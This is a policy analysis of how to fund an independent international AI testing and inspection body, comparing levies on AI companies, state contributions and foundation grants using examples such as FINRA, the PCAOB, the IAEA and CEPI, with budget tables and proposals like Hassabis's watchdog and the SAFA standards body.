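Pooling the money stops any one brokerage from threatening FINRA, but brokerages can still press together for something they all want, such as lower fines. AI companies disagree about many things, including open models and how fast to release new models. But they would probably unite against a costly inspection rule, and a pooled fund wouldn't protect the overseer from that pressure.

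### The overseers that AI companies have proposed

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that its funding should be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", so that it can attract the best technical staff and buy enough computing power. He didn't give a sum or a formula for dividing the cost.

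Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Hassabis wants independent experts to hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The watchdog would also write its own secret tests.

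Hassabis is one of three heads of leading AI companies who have proposed plans for overseeing AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan with Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, and Sam Altman's for an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. Several other technology executives praised Hassabis's plan. According to Kahn, the White House would probably see funding by the companies rather than taxpayers as an advantage.

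The 30-day review should be designed carefully, given what happened with drug deadlines. In the example body's budget, testing a model takes five specialists a full year, or 60 person-months. To finish in one month, the body would need 60 testers. If three developers submitted models together, it would need 180 testers but have only 150. The testers could examine each model less thoroughly, or start much earlier, while the developer was still training it. If the law let a developer release its model whenever the testers ran out of time, developers would gain by submitting late and answering questions slowly. Testers should therefore be able to extend a review, as long as they publish their reasons.

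Kahn quotes several critics of the plan. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" and inevitably leads to conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would accept a body funded by American industry as the arbiter of international standards.

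Hassabis's proposal at least gave the government a role. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator but set it aside after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

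OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

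SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside tests before release and accredit auditors. The companies hadn't decided whether it would test models itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they also hadn't set out its enforcement powers. 李 describes SAFA's duties and possible leaders in detail but mentions no funding terms. SAFA might not need much money if it only writes standards. At the example body's rates, standards cost $20 million a year, or $6.7 million for each of the three companies.

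The companies are also choosing the people who will oversee them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to run SAFA. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Barnes might well be a demanding adviser, since METR refuses money from AI companies. But if the companies can replace her, she can act independently only as long as they tolerate it.

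SAFA's funding would also be open to free riding. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta was not expected to be among the first companies SAFA evaluates. If customers trusted AI more because of SAFA, Meta would benefit without paying. The three founders might still pay, because they want governments to adopt their standards rather than someone else's. That motive makes the funding more likely to arrive, but it also gives outsiders a reason to distrust the standards.

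A voluntary body can still do useful work before a law exists, especially on incident reports. Its rules could require that founders' appointments end after two years and that a public authority then take over its budget. Without a fixed end date, the founders could keep control indefinitely.

### Separating the money from the choice of auditor

Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping company money out of work it could bias. Only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Research institutions and civil-society groups would carry out the evaluations.

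This arrangement protects the most sensitive decisions at low cost, since standards cost only a sixth as much as testing in the example body's budget. But tools can also influence results. If companies build software that is good at testing for cyberattacks and poor at detecting deception, evaluators may test for cyberattacks far more often. The evaluators would need money and authority to change the software themselves.

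Nguyen and colleagues also want each company's agreement to combine several years of funding with access to its models, including unreleased ones. That would make it harder for a company to quietly withdraw one or the other. This seems wise for voluntary agreements, but access should not depend on payment where the law can require both. Otherwise, a company disputing its bill could keep inspectors out until the dispute ended.

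The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit, so that companies could not choose their own. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made government agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise, so the government should oversee private auditors closely instead of doing all the technical work itself.

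This is close to the Gujarat system, except that the fees are opt-in, whereas Gujarat's plants had to be audited. A careful company might join to prove that its models are safe, while a careless one stays out. The clearinghouse could still succeed if large customers or insurers insisted on its audits, or if a law later made them compulsory.

The clearinghouse would also need enough auditors. Suppose six organisations can test a frontier model, but two have worked for the developer in the past year and a third shares investors with it. That leaves three, and if two of those are busy, the clearinghouse has no choice. A three-year cooling-off period would prevent more conflicts than a one-year period, but it might leave nobody to do the audit. Funding the training of new auditors may therefore do as much for independence as a stricter rule.

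OpenAI's recent agreements show what the clearinghouse would change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that six technology companies volunteered in September for audits and outside evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements in November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get unusually deep access, including to source code and training data. But OpenAI chose them, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Under the proposed system, the clearinghouse would have chosen the evaluators, and OpenAI could not have replaced one after a critical report.

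### Six rules for companies' money

The evidence supports six rules. Some have stronger support than others, and none of the existing institutions follows all of them.

Payment should be compulsory, so that a company can't stop paying after a bad report. The money should go into a pooled fund, with no link between a company's payment and the people who examine that company. A third party should assign the testers, preferably at random among those who are qualified and free of conflicts. Gujarat provides the strongest evidence for combining these three rules and for rechecking a sample of results. Repeating a fifth of the example body's computing runs would cost up to $10 million a year for computing, plus some staff time.

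The other rules cap the share of funding any one payer can provide, keep payers out of appointments and budget decisions, and require published accounts. The evidence for these rules is weaker because it comes from comparing institutions that differ in many ways.

| Arrangement | Compulsory payment | Pooled fund | Payer can't choose the examiner | Cap on a payer's share | Payers don't influence appointments or budget |
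|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly; they negotiate goals |
| FINRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly; they elect some governors |
| US audit regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No | No | Yes | No | Partly; Meta chose its first leaders |

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects auditing firms but gets most of its money from listed companies, which pay in proportion to their market value. Congress created it in 2002, after auditors had failed to expose accounting fraud at Enron. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. An auditing firm therefore can't threaten the budget.

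A similar charge could pay for AI oversight, since many listed companies use AI and would benefit from reliable tests. If companies with a total value of $60 trillion split the example body's $300 million in proportion to their value, a company worth $10 billion would pay $50,000. But most of these companies have never built a model and would reasonably ask why frontier developers weren't paying.

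The PCAOB also shows that an overseer can be compromised without its payers being involved. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB employees gave the auditing firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of them had moved to KPMG or were hoping for jobs there. An AI inspector who expects a well-paid job at a developer next year has a similar reason to help that developer. The example body could bar inspectors, for, say, two years after they leave, from working for any company they have inspected, but it would have to compensate them. Paying ten departing inspectors a year half of a $250,000 salary for two years would cost $2.5 million a year.

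Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. The board has overturned many of Meta's decisions. But Meta decides whether to add more when the money runs down. A $280 million trust would last the example body just over 11 months.

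Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, but it can ignore the board's advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. A trust can protect an overseer's salaries but doesn't give the overseer any power, so the example body would also need its right to inspect written into law.

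A cap on each payer's share is awkward in an industry with few large companies, because smaller ones can end up paying a higher rate. Under the earlier $300 million levy on AI revenue, OpenAI would pay $91 million and Anthropic $85 million. If no company could pay more than 20 per cent of the total, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google would each pay $60 million. Meta's bill would rise from $13 million to $24 million, and the three Chinese companies' combined bill from $20 million to $36 million. Meta would then pay 0.24 per cent of its AI revenue and OpenAI less than 0.09 per cent.

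The cap also matters much less for a compulsory levy than for voluntary gifts, because a company with a large bill can't threaten to stop paying. The example body could therefore apply a strict cap of perhaps 5 per cent ($15 million) to each voluntary donor and leave the levy uncapped.

Published accounts are the cheapest safeguard. They should list what each company paid, who tested its models, which reviews ran late and whether any outsider asked for changes to a report. Readers could then check whether large payers got gentler results. But with 30 models a year, it would take several years of data to detect anything short of blatant favouritism, so publication can only supplement the other rules.

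### States and foundations as payers

States can steer an overseer at least as forcefully as companies can. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW). It accused him of mismanagement, while he said it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget, and members feared it would stop paying. They dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The example body could make such pressure less effective by giving its director a single seven-year term and letting a panel of judges, not the member states, decide on dismissal for misconduct.

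States can also interfere with the choice of inspectors. Under its agreement with the IAEA, Iran can object to particular inspectors, and in 2023 it barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. An AI treaty could let a state reject an inspector only for a specific security reason, and only a few times a year. Rejecting one inspector shouldn't delay the visit. Assigning inspectors at random would also help, since no government could then arrange for friendly ones to visit its own companies.

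The rule against payers controlling the budget can't apply fully to states, because governments have to approve spending from public money. They could approve the total for three years and leave the choice of models and laboratories to the staff. A fixed scale also makes a state's contribution legally compulsory, although the UN's arrears show that states don't always pay what they owe on time.

Keeping companies out of appointments may give governments more influence. In 2025, the PCAOB's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The plan failed in the Senate. The PCAOB's compulsory income didn't protect it from either move. An international body would be safer if many states shared the appointments than if they were left to the governments that pay most or host the most AI companies.

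Foundations are easier to restrain than states because an overseer can refuse their money. The cap on voluntary gifts, the limits on earmarking and the publication of donors' names would apply to them. A grant should not give a foundation a board seat or the power to approve the choice of testers. The rule on compulsory payment can't apply to foundations, but paying the whole grant in advance has nearly the same effect. The overseer should also ask foundations whether they hold shares in AI companies.

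## Combining the sources in one funding plan

None of the four sources does well on all four tests for a safety body's money.

| Source | Amount | Steadiness | Independence | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State contributions | Good: rich countries could raise $300 million even without the United States and China | Fair: contributions are legal debts, but large states often pay late | Fair: many states share control, but a large payer can threaten to stop | Fair: members take an interest in the work, but large payers hold down the budget |
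| Company levy | Good: about 0.3% of two developers' revenue would be enough | Fair: the rate can rise when revenue falls, but American tariffs could make members drop the levy | Good, if payment is compulsory and goes into a common pool | Fair: it doesn't penalise caution, but careless developers pay no more than careful ones |
| Foundations | Fair: a few could afford it, but they now give far less | Poor: a board can change its priorities at any time | Fair: the body can refuse a gift, but many donors own AI shares | Good at the start: a conditional gift can bring in states |
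| Public donations | Poor: a pandemic appeal raised about $19 million a year online | Poor: people stop giving when the news moves on | Fair: no donor can threaten the body, but alarming findings bring in money | Poor: developers have no reason to change |

These scores are judgements, and the levy's are the least certain because no international body has ever charged AI companies. States have paid for inspectorates for decades, so the failings of state contributions are at least familiar. A levy also takes years to set up, so a new body needs other sources of money at first and would be wise to keep some of those other sources afterwards.

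### Dividing the $300 million

States could pay $120 million of the example body's budget, companies $135 million and foundations $45 million, so that no group supplies half of the money. Public donations would stay outside the budget and pay for extras such as translating reports, so a drop in donations wouldn't lead to job losses.

A levy of 0.1 per cent on the run rates used earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the $135 million. In October 2026, however, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion instead of about $70 billion. The levy would in any case be charged on booked revenue, which for July to September 2026 was $10 billion at OpenAI and about $17 billion at Anthropic (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). At that rate, the two companies would book $108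 billion a year (4 × $27 billion), and the levy would have to be 0.125 per cent to raise $135 million. Anthropic would pay $85 million and OpenAI $50 million.

The plan fixes the sum the levy must raise and lets the rate vary, because AI revenue changes too fast for a fixed rate to support a budget. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. A levy fixed at 0.1 per cent would have raised $30 million a year at the January run rate and $105 million a year at the August run rate.

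Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* explains that Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud providers, while OpenAI leaves out the providers' share. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $40, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI $60. Under a levy on reported revenue, Anthropic would pay two-thirds more than OpenAI for the same sale, so the overseer needs a single definition of revenue. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports that both companies made operating losses in the third quarter, so the overseer can't avoid the problem by basing the levy on profit.

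The next table assigns each source to parts of the example body's budget.

| Budget line | States | Levy | Foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | $4 million | – | $6 million |
| Incident registry | $20 million | – | – |
| Standards | $15 million | – | $5 million |
| Model testing | – | $120 million | – |
| Inspection | $25 million | $15 million | – |
| Security | $16 million | – | $24 million |
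| Administration | $40 million | – | – |
| Reserve | – | – | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$120 million** | **$135 million** | **$45 million** |

States pay for nearly all the permanent staff outside the testing programme, because their contributions don't fall when the AI industry has a bad year. They also pay the people who write the standards, so that companies don't fund the work of defining a safe model. The registry benefits every country, including those with no developers, which is a good reason to pay for it from general taxation.

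The levy pays for testing because developers cause that cost. When they release more models or build agents that take longer to test, the testing budget has to grow, and their revenue will probably have grown too. The levy also covers most of the inspectors' travel and equipment.

Foundations pay for things that the body could postpone or do without for a year. They cover the protected buildings and isolated networks, the meetings of the panel and the standards writers, and additions to the reserve. If the foundations left, the body could hold its meetings online and delay a new building. Networks that already hold confidential models would be harder to stop maintaining, so the body would have to replace part of the $24 million quickly.

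In practice all this money would go into one account, and staff could move it between programmes. The table is still useful because it settles in advance what the body cuts first when a particular source fails. Without such an agreement, managers would probably cut whatever was easiest, which at an inspectorate is often the visits.

### When one payer stops

The table below compares the combined plan with plans that rely entirely on the source that fails.

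| What goes wrong | Loss under the combined plan | Loss if that source paid for everything |
|---|---|---|
| The state with a 22% share stops paying | $26.4 million (8.8%) | $66 million (22%) |
| The companies' revenue halves and the levy rate stays fixed | $67.5 million (22.5%) | $150 million (50%) |
| All the foundations withdraw | $45 million (15%) | $300 million (100%) |
| Anthropic refuses to pay | $85 million (28%) | $189 million (63%) |

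Under the combined plan, the body could still pay its 505 staff after any one of these failures. Their salaries cost $161 million, and the worst of the failures would leave $215 million. If the levy were the body's only funding and Anthropic refused to pay, the body would have $111 million and would have to lay people off.

Two of the losses should be temporary or avoidable. If revenue halved after a pause in AI development, the body could double the rate from 0.125 to 0.25 per cent and collect the same amount. If Anthropic didn't pay its $85 million, it would owe the money as a debt, and a $75 million reserve would cover the gap for about ten months while a court collected it. Charging Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies as well would add $95 billion in AI revenue, on the earlier illustrative figures, and reduce Anthropic's share of the body's budget from 28 to 15 per cent.

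Having several sources makes a total loss of income much less likely, but doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose each source independently has a one in ten chance of failing completely in any year. A body with a single source of $300 million would lose an average of $30 million a year. A body with three sources would lose the same average amount, since 0.1 × ($120 million + $135 million + $45 million) is also $30 million. At least one of its sources would fail in 27 per cent of years (1 − 0.9³), nearly three times as often, but it would lose all its income only once in 1,000 years on average, instead of once in ten. An inspectorate should accept more frequent partial losses in return for fewer total ones, because it can survive a bad year much more easily than a year without income.

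This calculation assumes that the sources fail independently, which is optimistic. Suppose the United States refuses to pay its $26.4 million and also threatens tariffs until the other members suspend the levy. The body would lose $161.4 million, or 54 per cent of its budget, and couldn't pay all its staff. A plan that relied on states alone would lose only 22 per cent. The combined plan is therefore weaker against this threat, unless members that suspend the levy have to pay the missing money themselves.

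A crash in AI shares would also reduce income from company levies and foundation grants at the same time. If company revenue halved and foundations with AI shares cut their grants by 40 per cent, a fixed-rate levy and the grants would together bring in $85.5 million less. The body can protect itself by adjusting the levy rate and asking foundations to pay in advance.

### How a vaccine coalition began with mixed money

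The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases, has relied on states and foundations from the start. Its founders were the governments of India and Norway, the Gates Foundation, the medical research foundation Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. It launched in January 2017 with $460 million, almost half of the $1 billion it needed for its first five years (CEPI, 2017).

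| First funders | Sum |
|---|---|
| Japan | $125 million over five years |
| Norway | about $120 million over five years |
| Gates Foundation | $100 million over five years |
| Wellcome | $100 million over five years |
| Germany | $10.6 million for 2017, with more planned |

Foundations supplied more than two-fifths of CEPI's initial funding. India, although a founder, had not yet decided how much to give. CEPI hoped to raise the rest by the end of 2017, and Belgium, Australia and Canada joined. But a year after the launch it had only $625 million, Devex reported from the next Davos meeting.

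CEPI's second funding round took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when few politicians needed persuading to fund vaccines. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledged $300 million in advance and called on governments to follow, in an appeal published by Wellcome. At a conference in London in March 2022, donors pledged $1.535 billion, according to CEPI's *Global community comes together in support of 100 Days Mission* (2022). If that total includes the two foundations' money, their share had fallen to about a fifth, and CEPI's success now depended mainly on states. *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* (Ravelo, 2022) reported that CEPI had raised less than half of the $3.5 billion it had asked for, but expected further commitments.

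CEPI is now raising money for 2027 to 2031. According to Devex, it estimates that it needs $3.6 billion and has secured $1.1 billion, partly by carrying over earlier foundation money. In September 2026, Britain, Norway and Ethiopia pledged $240 million towards the remaining $2.5 billion. Norway promised 1 billion kroner, the same amount as in 2017. CEPI (2026) values this at $106 million, so the pledge's dollar value has fallen by $14 million because of the exchange rate, before counting nine years of inflation.

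Despite this, CEPI is still working, and is backing five vaccine candidates against the current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An organisation that funds vaccine projects can start fewer of them when money is short. But an inspectorate that raised only 44 per cent of its budget, the share CEPI raised in 2022, would have $132 million, which is less than its payroll of $161 million.

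CEPI is good evidence that foundations and a few governments can start an international body quickly and that other governments will join them. But it was still asking for pledges nine years after its launch, which suggests that voluntary money doesn't turn into permanent income by itself. So the founders of an AI body should agree on the levy and the states' shares before it opens, while the founding gift still gives them some influence.

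### A proposal to rely on foundations

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed funding plan for an international monitor that would look for AI systems acting outside human control. The money would come mainly from foundations for the first few years. The monitor would work largely from public evidence, such as conversations that users post online, internet records of unexpected connections and companies' public filings. It would have no power to regulate companies or enter their laboratories, and other organisations would handle emergencies.

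Bollinger and colleagues suggest about $50 million for the monitor's first two to three years, or $17 million to $25 million a year, which is at most a twelfth of the example body's budget. They base the sum on what comparable organisations have cost and don't break it down by task. Raising that much seems attainable, since METR announced $71 million in commitments over six months, though the monitor might have to ask the same donors.

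The first argument for foundation money is independence. A monitor funded by a government would be in an awkward position when it had to watch how AI systems behave in that government's country. Foundations don't have this problem, and those that already fund AI safety have shown that they will pay for expensive technical staff. Foundations can also plan beyond the next election.

Bollinger and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of foundation funding. Foundation boards are unelected, and donors concerned with AI safety tend to share assumptions about which dangers matter and how soon they will arrive. These assumptions could influence what the monitor looks for and how it presents its findings. Most of these donors are in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain, so the monitor might neglect risks that matter more elsewhere. Seeking donors in other regions brings different problems,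 because foundations in the Gulf, China or Europe may be close to governments with their own interests in AI.

The paper also warns that foundations can abandon a cause faster than elections change a government. This seems to conflict with its claim that foundations have longer time horizons, but both can be true because foundations can support a cause for a long time without being obliged to.

Bollinger and colleagues recommend limits on what any one funder or region can contribute to the monitor. Governments would pay through international arrangements, so that the monitor would not depend on a single government for its money. Company money that passes through another foundation or a donor-advised fund would count as company money. The monitor could accept computing power, access to models and seconded staff from developers, but only under written agreements that keep the developers out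 of its analysis and publications. It should not depend on developers' computers for its own work.

They don't say how high the limits should be, and the regional limit could be hard to meet. If American foundations could provide no more than 40 per cent, the monitor would need $30 million from other countries, where far fewer donors fund this work. A strict limit might therefore delay the launch by years. Starting with a loose limit and tightening it each year would be more practical, as long as the schedule is fixed in advance.

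A monitor like this could start without a treaty, so it is a sensible first stage for a larger body. It couldn't replace inspections, though. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that much of the most revealing evidence is in the private records of developers and cloud providers, and that access to them will probably require regulation.

### From a founding gift to permanent income

The example body could move from foundation money to compulsory payments over six years. The table assumes that the founding treaty takes effect at the start of year 2.

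| Year | Foundations | States | Levy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $10 million | – | $50 million |
| 2 | $45 million | $60 million | – | $105 million |
| 3 | $45 million | $90 million | – | $135 million |
| 4 | $45 million | $120 million | $60 million | $225 million |
| 5 | $45 million | $120 million | $135 million | $300 million |
| 6 | $20 million | $135 million | $145 million | $300 million |
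| 7 onwards | – | $150 million | $150 million | $300 million |

In year 1, foundations and a few supportive governments pay for an interim organisation that sets up the incident registry and drafts standards. The foundations should pledge larger sums for later years on the condition that enough states join, as Warren Buffett did for the nuclear fuel bank.

The treaty takes effect in year 2, once states that account for half of the UN scale have ratified it. They pay their normal shares of the states' $120 million, or $60 million in total. By year 3 members account for three-quarters of the scale and pay $90 million, and the body can hire its first testers. From year 4 the members divide the full $120 million among themselves, even if some states still haven't joined. If the United States and China both stayed out, Germany would owe $11.8 million instead of $6.8 million.

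One year is very little time to ratify a treaty. If ratification takes longer, the foundations could repeat year 1 for $40 million each time, but they should say at the outset how many times they will do this. After two repeats, for example, they could shrink the organisation to a permanent incident registry.

The levy should start automatically, because a second vote by members would give opponents another chance to stop it, as happened with the shipping charge. The treaty could set the start for the first January after customers in member countries are buying at least $40 billion worth of AI a year and those countries' courts can enforce the bills. Raising $135 million from $40 billion of sales would take a rate of 0.34 per cent. In year 4 the levy would bring in only $60 million, because the testing programme would still be hiring.

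Sales would be a better trigger for the levy than a serious incident or a certain level of AI capability, because they are much easier to measure. Some governments might prefer to wait for one of the other two, but the body would then get its money after it most needed testers. A developer could also postpone a levy tied to capability by disputing a test result.

Foundation money ends after year 6, when the foundations will have paid $240 million in total. The grant agreements should state that date, and the treaty should include from the start the increases in other funding that will replace the grants, so that no parliament has to find new money at the last moment. By then the first buildings and networks should be finished, and their running costs can move to the states and the levy. Foundations could still pay for separate research, but the example body should be able to do all its required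 work without them.

### How to judge a funding plan

Anyone assessing a proposed plan can start with these questions:

- What will the body cost each year, and for which jobs? A single total for several years can conceal that there is money for reports but none for inspections.
- Which payments are debts, and which are promises? Compulsory payments and money already in the bank should at least cover the payroll. In the combined plan, states and companies owe $255 million a year, against salaries of $161 million.
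- How much is left if the largest payer stops? The answer should include the time it takes to collect the debt or find a replacement.
- Could one event stop two sources? A trade dispute and a fall in AI shares are the obvious candidates.
- How much of the money is cash? The body can't pay salaries with model credits, and it can't freely examine a company whose computers it has borrowed.
- Would a damaging report reduce the body's income? If so, who would decide on the cut?
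- What replaces the temporary money, and does that need another vote?
- Does the plan work without the United States and China? In the combined plan, the remaining states' bills would rise by 72 per cent. If the members' share of AI sales matched the earlier illustrative figures, the levy rate would rise from 0.125 to about 0.29 per cent.

A plan can pass all of these checks and still fail gradually. Late payment is usually the earliest sign, and the year-end total can hide it. The date by which the institution has collected half of its annual income is a better measure. If that date moves from March to July over a few years, the institution is running short of cash, even if every member eventually pays. If managers are already using the reserve to pay ordinary salaries, they probably know about the shortage.

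Other signs appear in the body's work. It may carry out fewer inspections with the same number of staff, or testing posts may stay empty while it borrows more computing power from developers. A rising share of earmarked money means that donors are choosing more of the programme. If the foundations agree to "one more year" after year 6, governments have learned that they can wait, and the levy or the states' increases have probably not arrived on time.
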